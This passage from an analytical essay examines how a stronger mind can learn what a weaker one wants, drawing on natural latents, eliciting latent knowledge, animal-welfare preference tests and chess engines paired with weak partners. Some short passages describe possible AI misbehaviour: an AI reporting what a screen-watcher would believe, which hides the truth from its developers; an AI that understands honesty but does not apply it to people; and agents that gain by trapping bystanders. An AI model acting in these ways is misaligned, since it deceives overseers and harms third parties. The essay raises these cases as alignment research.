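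An assistant that tried to give people the observations they prefer would misjudge what they want. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Several of the worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures show mass graves only where news crews have found them. The person ranks the worlds with visible graves low, and the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead, but then the person would have to foresee the actions' effects and have concepts for them. Someone in the Middle Ages, for example, could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

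The assistant has to identify the real things that people's concepts point to before it can serve them. If it relies on the person's model of the world, it will repeat the person's mistakes, but its own model may not include the thing the person values. Wentworth asks when a latent variable in one mind corresponds to something in the world, or in another mind's model, and how anyone could tell what it corresponds to. Some concepts, such as ghosts, correspond to nothing in the world. The concept of a tree almost certainly corresponds to something, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps it predict what others will be like.

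The problem would remain even if the person reasoned better. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty, discussed in the previous section, was that an observer can't separate people's goals from their mistakes. Wentworth's imaginary person reasons perfectly, but an observer still can't tell from their choices how much they care for strangers whom none of those choices affect.

Wentworth thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The barrier looks somewhat lower now that language models learn human concepts from human writing, but a system that talks sensibly about home could still aim at something slightly different when it acts. There may also be no single correct way to handle a concept that fails to match. If two widows who leave food out for ghosts learned that ghosts don't exist, one might stop and the other might carry on, so an assistant would need to know what each would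 want done about her mistake.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that concepts of a certain kind will carry over. Imagine two minds, Alice and Bob, that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ might be the molecules in two separate regions of a sealed container of gas, and $\Lambda_A$ the temperature. A variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

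- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In symbols, $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. Measuring it in either region gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one region don't help predict those in the other.

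Suppose that Alice's and Bob's variables both meet the mediation condition. Then Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable accounts for everything that the two parts have in common. If Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob might use $X_1$ itself or $X_2$ itself as his variable. Alice's variable can be translated in both cases only if she can work it out from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. Small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the translation.

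If an assistant's own variable meets the mediation condition, the weaker party's concept needs to meet only the redundancy condition. Suppose a simple mind notices only whether a coin lands mostly heads or mostly tails, while a cleverer one thinks about the coin's exact bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In two batches of 1,000 flips, the same side will nearly always win both unless the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other. (A fair coin toss has one bit.) Their theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits. The cleverer mind can therefore serve the simple mind's wish for a coin that lands mostly heads, even if it doesn't normally think in those terms.

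The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The two minds must divide the evidence into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them, though they can disagree about everything else. The assistant's concept must also fully explain how the parts are connected. With a wide capability gap, the assumption of equal predictions will often fail where help is most valuable. The owner expects a day at the clinic to lead to a comfortable month, and the dog doesn't. The theorem applies much better to the food bowl, because the owner and the dog have similar expectations about it. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the two minds still have to discover which words or signals refer to which variables.

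### Dignity and home

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, says that work on natural latents very rarely deals with concepts like friendship or goodness, though these matter a great deal for what people want from AI. It proposes working through a wider set of examples, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. Home and dignity aren't on the list, but we can see roughly how they would do as test cases.

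If a person's home is just where they live, it comes close to being a natural latent. Where they slept in either March or May reveals it, and once the address is known, where they slept in one month adds little information about where they slept in the other. But a woman in a nursing home who asks to go home may mean the house she sold, the house she grew up in, or the company of people who have known her for years. Where she sleeps suggests the nursing home, but her photographs suggest somewhere else, so the redundancy condition fails.

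Dignity probably fails both conditions. Suppose the two parts of the evidence are how the nurses talk to a patient and how they wash him. They may talk to him courteously but forget to draw the curtain when they wash him, so neither part alone is enough to tell whether they respect his dignity. Understaffing can also make both worse, so the two would remain correlated even if we knew how much the nurses respected his dignity. A different choice of evidence might work better, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose it.

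This only removes the guarantee. Some possible mind could explain the same evidence with concepts from which nobody could work out dignity, but a particular mind may still understand dignity well. A nurse from another country probably does, and so might an AI that has learned from what people have written about dignity.

Commenters on the post gave two reasons why a much more capable AI might differ from that nurse. One doubted that even chairs form a natural category, since a rocking chair and an airline seat are alike in that one person can sit on them. A mind that never sat down might have no use for the concept. Another commenter brought up honesty. People who put out poisoned bait deceive the ants that carry it home, but few would call this dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. If honesty applies only between minds on a similar level, an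 AI could understand the concept perfectly and still not apply it to people. This worry is harder to dismiss than the one about chairs because better translation would not fix it.

### From the stronger mind to the weaker

An assistant may also have to express what it knows in the weaker party's concepts, so that the weaker party can judge its plans. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, published a report on a version of this problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and its developers want to train it to tell them. They can train it on questions that people can already answer, but on those questions an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that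 predicts what a person watching the screen would believe, so both would do equally well in training.

ARC later worked on mathematical ways to explain why a network behaves as it does, partly hoping to notice when it gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. This might alert people to the thief without translating anything. The general problem is still open.

Chess is an easier place to test translation because players can check whether a new concept helps them find good moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who hold or have held world titles. They searched for patterns of internal activity that were stronger along the moves AlphaZero chose than along those it considered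 and rejected. They kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know them, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder for not being distinctive enough of AlphaZero's own games.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

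| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, since whole-number changes with that average and split would give a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance still wouldn't easily explain the gain, but no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general.

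An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and gives examples of what they did and didn't learn. One concept involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which in one line allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material.

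The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words and taught them entirely by example. This is encouraging, because it means people can learn to use a concept nobody has managed to name. But the pupils were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that a machine could learn easily. Nobody tried to teach people the discarded candidates, many of which were probably familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the 97.6% figure is not an estimate of how much lies beyond human understanding. The grandmasters and AlphaZero also had the same board, rules and aim. An assistant asking someone to judge a plan for their life would have to convey what was at stake, and no final score would show whether the person had understood.

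### From the weaker mind to the stronger

Attempts to decode animal signals test translation in the other direction. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) sets out three requirements for a machine to talk with an animal. The machine would have to use the animal's own signals rather than teach it new ones, use them in several contexts, and get the kind of measurable response that another member of the species would get.

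Yovel and Rechavi see three main obstacles to using AI to communicate with animals. First, AI can generate new animal sounds, but people find it hard to tell what context a sound belongs to, and they judge from what human senses perceive. Second, AI tends to pick up accidental patterns, so researchers have to check its interpretations by testing how animals respond. Third, animals communicate about a restricted set of things, such as danger and courtship. This limit would remain even if the AI worked perfectly, because a dog may have no signal for most of what its owner needs to ask.

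The best-established method doesn't need AI. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, a 2025 review of research on crows and their relatives, describes how researchers record what is happening when a bird calls, then play the call back when that isn't happening and see whether other birds react as predicted. Researchers have identified calls about predators, food, mating and group movement this way. These experiments use the birds' own signals and measure their responses, so they meet much of Yovel and Rechavi's standard. However, the findings come from separate studies, and playing back a call is far from holding a conversation.

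Recent work with whales and dolphins is more ambitious but has established less about meaning. *Leveraging artificial intelligence in bioacoustics for animal health monitoring and early diagnosis*, a review from April 2026, describes neural networks that analyse the clicks of sperm whales, and reports that the clicks show signs of syntax and a vocabulary. However, a system can detect such structure without identifying what the clicks refer to. The review also describes an exchange of sounds between researchers and a female humpback whale off Alaska, but one exchange with one whale can't show that the researchers could hold such exchanges in several contexts. In December 2025, *Acoustic analysis of bottlenose dolphin vocalizations for behavioral classification in controlled settings* made images of 3,111 whistles available for AI research. The dolphins whistled significantly more during activity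 sessions than at night, but this doesn't show what the whistles mean.

More recordings of captive animals may not help much. *Utterance evolution*, a review from May 2026, points out that chimpanzees have a particular bark for hunting monkeys, which researchers will never hear from captive chimpanzees that have nothing to hunt. Zacarian, of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication, told Nautilus that AI was an assistive tool comparable to a microscope and would not become a Rosetta Stone for every species.

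Even a perfect translation would give the assistant only what the animal could express. A crow's alarm call may reveal that it has seen a predator, but to learn how much food the crow would give up to live somewhere safer, researchers have to offer it that choice.

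## Experiments that ask animals what they want

A dog's owner can't ask it whether it would rather keep its tooth, but can offer it two bowls and see which one it eats from. Animal-welfare scientists have turned this kind of observation into controlled experiments. Unlike the observer in most formal models, they can choose the animal's options, and they can also examine its body to see whether its choices are good for it.

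### Letting hens choose

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Marian Dawkins argued that preference tests might help answer the question, since nobody could measure suffering directly. She first gave hens continuous access to both a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and was surprised that they showed no preference. The hens may not have seen much difference, because both were indoors and the pen was mainly larger, with wood shavings on the floor.

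Dawkins gave hens a choice between a cage and an outside run. Hens used to living outside consistently chose the run by a wide margin, while hens from battery cages came to prefer it only once it was familiar. A researcher who tested the caged hens only on the first day might have concluded that they liked cages.

Dawkins then tested one preference against another. *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978) reports that hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass to wire, but chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981) reports that hens entered cages so small that they could hardly turn round, to get to a floor with litter. A farmer who assumed that hens mostly want space would have missed this preference.

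How highly hens rank litter depends on the method. *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987) used operant conditioning, in which an animal performs a task to get a reward, and found that litter was a low priority compared with extra space. Harris (2006) offered six hens sand and sawdust and found no clear relation between which one a hen chose and how hard it would work for each. The European research project LayWel concluded that scientists still hadn't established how much hens value dustbathing, partly because the birds were reared differently and partly because hens also forage in litter.

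### What mink will pay to swim

A hen that prefers grass to wire might care about the difference very much or hardly at all. Researchers can measure how much an animal wants something by making it work to get it. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that how hard an animal will work for something is an index of how it feels about it. She gave special weight to *inelastic demand*, which means that the animal keeps working for something as the effort required increases. She argued that an animal is very likely to suffer if such a thing is withheld.

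The best-known test of this kind concerned American mink, which fur farmers keep in wire cages about 90 cm long. Wild mink patrol one to four kilometres of territory and hunt partly in water. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough wanted to know whether farmed mink still wanted any of this after more than seventy generations in captivity. In *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* (2001), they describe giving eight males and eight females each a farm cage and seven extra compartments, which held:

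- a pool 1.5 m long and half a metre wide, with 20 cm of water;
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel;
- a box of hay that could serve as a second nest;
- novel objects, such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily;
- toys to chew, such as tennis balls;
- a plastic tunnel;
- nothing, to test whether the mink simply wanted more space.

To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a one-way door. The researchers loaded the doors with a different weight each week and recorded every visit. They then calculated four measures of value. The first was the heaviest door a mink would push, and the second was the total weight it pushed. The third was consumer surplus, the area under a graph of visits against price. The fourth was the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage fall in visits for each 1% rise in price:

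$$E = -\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{visits})}{\Delta \ln(\text{price})}$$

If doubling the weight cuts a mink's visits from 20 a day to 18, $E$ is about 0.15 and demand is inelastic. If it cuts them to 8, $E$ is about 1.3.

The pool ranked first among the seven compartments on all four measures. Over the whole experiment, the mink pushed 17% more weight to reach it than to reach the hay, according to Milius's *Consumer survey*. Mason and colleagues also put food behind its own door for comparison. They later blocked four compartments for 24 hours at a time and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 of the mink. The table combines their hormone results with the door weights given in the European Food Safety Authority's 2025 review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*.

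| Resource | Heaviest door pushed, on average | Cortisol after 24 hours without it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.06 kg | up 50% |
| Pool | 2.00 kg | up 34% |
| Hay box | in between | no increase |
| Empty compartment | in between | no increase |
| Plastic tunnel | 1.31 kg | not tested |
| Toys | 1.28 kg | not tested |

An average mink weighs about 2 kg, so the mink were pushing roughly their own weight to swim. The researchers' manuscript lists doors only up to 1.25 kg, which can't be right if the average maximum was 2 kg. The European review gives a maximum of 3 kg. The manuscript also reports that the cortisol increases after losing food and losing the pool did not differ significantly, but the test value printed beside this, 2.47, would be significant with 14 animals, so one of the two must be a mistake. In any case, failing to find a difference among 14 mink is weak evidence that losing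 the pool is as stressful as going hungry.

Mason and colleagues concluded that cages frustrate mink, particularly by preventing them from swimming. But Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, including Cooper, reviewed the evidence in *To swim or not to swim* (2008) and judged that swimming is probably not an innate need, and that water more likely creates the desire to swim. In one study they cite, 14 of 40 mink with a bath never entered it. In another, 11 mink swam between 0 and 177 times in a day. When mink had to press a lever for two minutes in the water or two minutes on a running wheel, they worked equally hard for both, even though wild mink don't need wheels.

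The hormone result is also uncertain. In a later experiment by Mason and a colleague, mink scrabbled at the blocked door but showed no significant hormone response. A third group, however, found raised levels for up to two weeks. Mink like to drink from the pool, so those shut out may have been short of water, which can raise cortisol. But mink with a free bowl of drinking water still worked to reach the pool. Vinke and colleagues also point out that closing a door an animal is used to opening may upset it, whatever is on the other side.

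Tests that make animals work harder for a resource also have a more general weakness, which is that the number of visits can understate how much an animal wants it. As the doors got heavier, mink visited the water less often but stayed longer and swam more on each visit. The heaviest door a mink will push is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how the mink spaces its visits. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) also argue, in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, that elasticity can misrepresent how strongly an animal is motivated. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason and colleagues accept that the baseline effort needed to reach a resource affects its elasticity, but report that their four measures agreed well with one another and predicted the mink's hormone levels.

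The evidence indicates that most mink who have had water to swim in want it badly. It is much less clear whether mink who have never had it, including most farmed mink, are worse off without it.

### Lame chickens and painkillers

Chickens bred for meat often go lame, and farmers and scientists have disagreed about whether lameness hurts them. Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, trained lame and sound birds to distinguish two feeds of different colours, one of which contained a painkiller. They then offered both feeds together. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds, and more severely lame birds chose a higher proportion of it. The drug also helped lame birds walk better, and larger doses helped more.

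The comparison with non-lame birds makes this result persuasive, because a bird that just liked the colour or taste of the drugged feed would have chosen it whether or not it was lame. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, the same drug cut the time lame birds took to cross an obstacle course from 34 seconds to 18, while non-lame birds took 11 seconds with or without it. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes an earlier study with similar results, in which arthritic rats dosed themselves with painkillers and healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

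However, Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016) note in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens’ performance* that a 2011 study failed to replicate the feed-choice result. In their own tests, two anti-inflammatory drugs let lame birds stand longer in shallow water before sitting down, but the birds did not cross an obstacle more often. Such drugs might loosen a stiff joint without relieving pain, so the researchers tried an opioid to separate the two effects, but it seemed to make the birds sleepy. After considering other studies, they still concluded that the anti-inflammatory drugs probably relieved some pain.

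A bird in pain may also not choose a painkiller if the drug doesn't work on its kind of pain. In *Self-administration of an Analgesic Does Not Alleviate Pain in Beak Trimmed Chickens*, Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008) offered carprofen to birds whose beaks had been cut, and it did not seem to help them.

The lame chickens could choose well because their training let them learn how each feed affected them. They ate one colour, felt better soon afterwards, and could try again the next day. The dog with the infected tooth can't learn this way, because it can't try the clinic several times before it decides.

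### Reading mood from ambiguous cues

Some tests try to measure how an animal feels without offering it the thing in question. They draw on the finding that anxious and depressed people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous information. Harding, Paul and Mendl introduced the animal version, the *judgement-bias test*, in 2004. They taught rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and not to press it when they heard another, to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise. Then they played tones in between. Some of the rats had been living in unpredictable conditions, with damp bedding one day and an unfamiliar companion the next. These rats were slower to press, and pressed less often, at tones close to the one that meant food, as if they were less inclined to expect a good outcome.

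Judgment bias tests, which infer an animal's mood from its response to an ambiguous signal such as a tone, can help where choice tests fail. A mink that has never seen a pool can't show that it wants one by pushing a door, but researchers could compare the moods of mink raised with and without pools. The results can be hard to interpret, though, because a rat may press a lever more often when it is hungrier, and an animal that hears enough unrewarded tones will learn that they bring no reward. The test also doesn't identify the cause of a mood. If it showed that a dog with a toothache was in a low mood, the owner would still have to find the bad tooth.

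### When animals choose badly

A choice test shows what an animal wants now, so it is most reliable as a measure of welfare when the consequences of the choice arrive quickly. Dogs would choose chocolate, which poisons them, over dry food in any test that ended before they fell ill. Natural selection gave animals tastes that served their ancestors reasonably well, but those tastes can be a poor guide to foods and places their ancestors never encountered.

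An assistant that tests an animal's preference only once may mistake unfamiliarity for dislike. Dawkins's caged hens needed time to learn that they liked the run, and some animals may never try something for long enough to learn this. Mink that had to be introduced to water often sat beside it for long periods without going in, and an early study found that hand-raised mink never swam well as adults unless they had encountered water when young.

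Captivity can also produce wants that a freer animal might not have. A mink may work to reach a running wheel because its cage gives it nowhere to run. If so, its effort is good evidence that the cage lacks something, but poor evidence that a good life for mink includes wheels.

Experience can create wants too. The European review describes mink that grew up with a small bowl of water and then lost it for four months. They paced, made other repetitive movements and chewed their own fur more than mink that had never had a bowl. On a simple desire theory, this is a reason never to give farmed mink such a bowl, since they can't miss what they don't know. The same reasoning would justify keeping the monk of the first section from hearing about kitchens. Many people will think that an assistant who prevents wants so that they can't be frustrated is serving its own convenience.

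The hardest case is an outcome that the animal cannot foresee. A hen choosing the outside run knows about grass and daylight but probably not about parasites, or about a fox that hasn't come yet. Repeated trials can't teach it about a danger that it would meet only once. The hen's choice is still evidence of how much it values grass, so an assistant can use the choice for that and rely on its own knowledge of foxes. The researcher also decides which options the animal gets. Mink could show that they valued a pool only because someone had thought of building one. A much more capable assistant could offer people options they had never considered. But if it relied on their choices between unfamiliar options with slow effects, it would often have the same problem as a researcher testing caged hens on the first day.

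### Healthy, with what they want

Dawkins answers these difficulties by defining good welfare as animals "being healthy and having what they want" (quoted in *Near and Dear?*). A vet can check for dangers that the animal can't foresee, and choice tests can reveal frustrations that a medical examination would miss. Fur farmers, for example, had defended their cages by pointing to the good health and breeding success of their mink, which doesn't show whether the mink had what they wanted.

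Dawkins deliberately leaves feelings out of her definition of welfare. She thinks scientists can improve animals' lives without first solving the problem of consciousness. Most welfare researchers consider the capacity to feel a crucial part of welfare, and they can fairly object that health and satisfied wants matter because of how they make the animal feel. *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful* (2023) treats the questions of whether animals are healthy and have what they want as a route to their feelings, on the grounds that such animals have more positive moods and emotions.

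*Language Should Reflect Biological Knowledge* (2025) instead defines welfare as an animal's state as it tries to cope with its environment. On this view, health is part of welfare, so listing the two separately makes no sense. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* (2025) reports that after nearly sixty years of research there is still no commonly accepted understanding of animal welfare.

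For an assistant, the more practical problem is that what an animal wants can conflict with what keeps it healthy. Taking the dog home gives it what it wants but leaves it ill, while taking it to the clinic treats the illness against its wishes. Answering Dawkins's questions reveals a problem in both cases but not which is worse. The questions also concern one animal at a time, so a healthy cat that hunts whenever it likes meets both tests, regardless of the harm to birds. Still, an assistant that had to answer both questions honestly would avoid the common mistakes of indulging an animal until it is ill and keeping it healthy but miserable.

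### Inferring what worms and mice are after

Unlike choice tests, which require someone to build doors for the animal to choose between, reward inference needs only a record of behaviour. The computer scientists who first set out the problem in 2000 hoped partly to model how animals learn, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred a reward that would explain the movements of worms about a millimetre long. Worms raised at a constant temperature with food later head for that temperature, while starved worms avoid it. From the worms' tracks, the researchers inferred that fed worms responded both to the temperature and to how fast it was changing, while starved worms responded only to the temperature. The inferred reward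 is a useful, compact description of what the worm does. It doesn't require the worm to have goals, since a thermostat's behaviour could be described the same way.

Mice change what they are after from minute to minute. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) therefore lets the reward vary over time:

$$r(s,a,t) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} w(t)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists features of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, such as getting closer to water, and $w(t)$ is how much each feature matters at time $t$. For a thirsty mouse, the weight on water should fall after it drinks. The researchers checked the method in simulations where they knew the true reward and then applied it to real mice. They could recover rewards only in settings they had divided into a limited number of situations, such as a maze.

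Nobody knows a real animal's true reward, so researchers have tried comparing the rewards they infer with signals inside the animal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used recordings of mice exploring an arena that contained no explicit rewards. The inferred rewards correlated with the mice's levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The correlation was moderate when the model gave each action a fixed reward, and higher when it allowed the reward to vary around an average. The researchers chose a lopsided pattern of variation partly because dopamine signals are known to have one, so the agreement is slightly less independent than it looks.

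This is an advance on using behaviour alone, which cannot separate wants from mistakes without added assumptions. But neuroscientists associate this kind of dopamine much more with animals wanting and seeking something than with liking it once they get it. A model that matched dopamine perfectly might therefore show what drives a mouse but not what it enjoys. Animals also influence one another, and *MA-UITD* (2026) extends reward inference to several interacting agents.

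### Machines that read calls and faces

Other researchers train software to recognise emotion directly. In 2022, Briefer and colleagues published one of the largest such studies, using 7,414 calls from 411 pigs. Their neural network classified calls as positive or negative with 91.5% accuracy. A 2025 model covering seven species of hoofed animals reached about 89%. Feighelstein and colleagues (2022) used images of cats' faces, and their software correctly identified whether a cat was in pain from surgery about 72% of the time.

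These percentages measure agreement with labels, so how well they reflect the animals' feelings depends on how the labels were chosen. Briefer and colleagues had no reports from the pigs of how they felt, so they labelled each call by the situation, counting calls during suckling as positive and calls during castration as negative. Few people would dispute those two labels, but a piglet might be frightened while it suckles, and the network would learn to classify that call as positive. The cat researchers compared photographs taken before and after an operation, but a cat may look different afterwards because it is still groggy from the anaesthetic.

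Labels based on human judgement are riskier, since people disagree widely even about whether a dog at the vet is afraid. A model trained on owners' opinions would reproduce their mistakes. Most dogs mask dental pain, so the model could agree with owners 95% of the time and still might label a dog with an abscess as content. Labels from painkiller tests would be better, because they depend on how the animal responds to relief. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, used such a test on hens with broken keel bones, which learned to associate one place with a painkiller and another with salt water. But the test took twelve half-hour sessions per hen, so labelling thousands of photographs this way would be slow.

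### Comparing a pig with a shrimp

An assistant that serves several species has to compare their welfare, and testing how hard an animal will work for something doesn't help much with that. If a mink will push a two-kilogram weight to go swimming, the test measures its wish to swim against its own effort, which can't be converted into a hen's effort.

The Rethink Priorities estimates for pigs and shrimps, which came up earlier, are of *welfare ranges*. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel, as a share of the same distance for a human. If a pig's range is one half, lifting it from its worst state to its best does half as much good as doing the same for a person. The estimates also allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Anima International gives the group's figures with their 90% intervals:

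| Animal | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The pig's median is well above the shrimp's, but if the pig were at the bottom of its interval and the shrimp at the top, one shrimp would count for about 230 pigs. Both extremes are unlikely to be right together, but an assistant that used only the medians would hide most of its uncertainty.

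The figures also rest on strong assumptions. Rethink Priorities assumed hedonism, so a mink's wish to swim matters only because of how swimming, or being unable to swim, feels. It assumed that equal amounts of pleasure or pain matter equally whoever feels them. Because nobody can observe how strong a feeling is, it estimated ranges using traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as particular kinds of learning and behaviour, and using features of the nervous system.

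How much those traits should count is mostly a matter of judgement. If an animal's welfare range is proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power $n$, and it has a hundredth as many neurons as a person, then its range is one hundredth of a person's when $n$ is 1, a tenth when $n$ is one half, and the same when $n$ is 0. No experiment has settled the value of $n$ or shown that this is the right kind of formula. One of the post's reviewers puts the human range at anywhere from one to about 100,000 times a chicken's. An assistant could learn from choice tests that a lame chicken wants the painkiller, but not how many chickens it would have to treat to do as much good as treating one person.

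## Experiments with machines that help weaker partners

In the animal experiments, people were the more capable partners. Computer scientists have also given machines that role, usually in games, where the researchers know what the weaker partner is trying to do and can count how often it succeeds.

### A strong chess engine with a weak partner

Chess players often copy a move from a top engine (a chess-playing program) and then find that they can't follow it up. The move may be best only for someone who will find a difficult continuation three turns later. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether a strong engine could choose moves that a weak partner could build on.

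The strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia, which its developers trained to predict the moves of human players, in this case players near the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. Leela's rating was about 3050, and those players were rated about 1100. The two ratings come from different scales, but if they were comparable, the weaker side would score about one point in 75,000 games.

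Teams of one strong and one weak chess player competed in two formats. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before every move decided which partner would make it, and the partners couldn't consult each other. In the hand-and-brain format, the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chose which piece of that type to move and where.

One team always had Leela as its strong player. The other team had one of three agents designed with the weak partner in mind:

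- The *tree* agent looked ahead using only Maia's predictions of what players would do and who would win.
- The *expector* agent had copies of the other players. In the tag-team format, it considered every way the next two coin flips might fall and picked the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averaged over the moves its partner might make with each type of piece.
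- The *attuned* agent was a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives the scores against Leela's team and against Leela alone, counting a draw as half a win. The last row is for a team whose "strong" player was a second Maia.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
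| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The tree agent almost never took a point from Leela in ordinary chess, yet its teams beat Leela's teams in both formats. A player's strength is therefore different from its usefulness to a weaker partner. The agents didn't win just by being weaker and more like their partner, since a second Maia was more like the partner than any of them and did much worse.

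In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but its weak partner, Maia, played better with it than with Leela, and this improvement was larger. The expector's average move lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Maia's average move lowered it by 3.37 points when paired with the expector and by 4.21 when paired with Leela.

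Only some of the agents' success came from helping their partners. The opposing team also had a weak player, and the agents could set traps for it. When Hamade and colleagues restricted the expector to trapping the opposing weak player, it scored 62.5%, compared with 57% when they restricted it to helping its own partner. In hand and brain, the tree agent had the best results of all, even though its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than those the partner would have picked alone. It compensated by leading the opponents into bigger mistakes. A team's score is therefore a poor measure of how much the weaker partner benefits, and outside a game, an assistant that worked this way might help its user by harming a bystander.

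The agents also needed an accurate idea of how their partner played. Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of another engine, Stockfish, which was about as good as Maia but played in a very different style. Both the expector and the attuned agent then lost to Leela's team, scoring 44%. They did better when partnered with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players. An expector that knew only how a typical player of about the same rating plays beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23, and its median score was 53.3%. So an assistant may not need a detailed model of the particular person it serves, but it does need to know what kind of player it is helping, and a dog's owner has no large archive of other dogs' decisions from which to learn the equivalent.

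### Tests with people

No human played in the 2024 study. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea on 20 players in 600 games. They compared the move Stockfish ranked highest with the move that would lead to the best result if someone with the player's rating played on from there. They estimated the second move using a model trained on 256 million positions from human games. In each game, the player started just after one of these moves, or after a typical human move, and finished the game against a human-like program.

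Players rated under 2000 did significantly better after the moves chosen with them in mind than after Stockfish's, but there was no difference among the strongest players. The simulations had correctly predicted that most players would benefit, but they misjudged the size of the benefit for nearly everyone. They had predicted a gap of at least 20 percentage points at every level, while the real gap was more than 35 points for the weakest players and about zero for the strongest.

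These gaps are much larger than a player would notice in normal use, because the researchers picked positions where they expected a big difference. In simulations from random positions, the advantage over Stockfish was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. The players also could not reject a move, but a real user might distrust one that looked odd.

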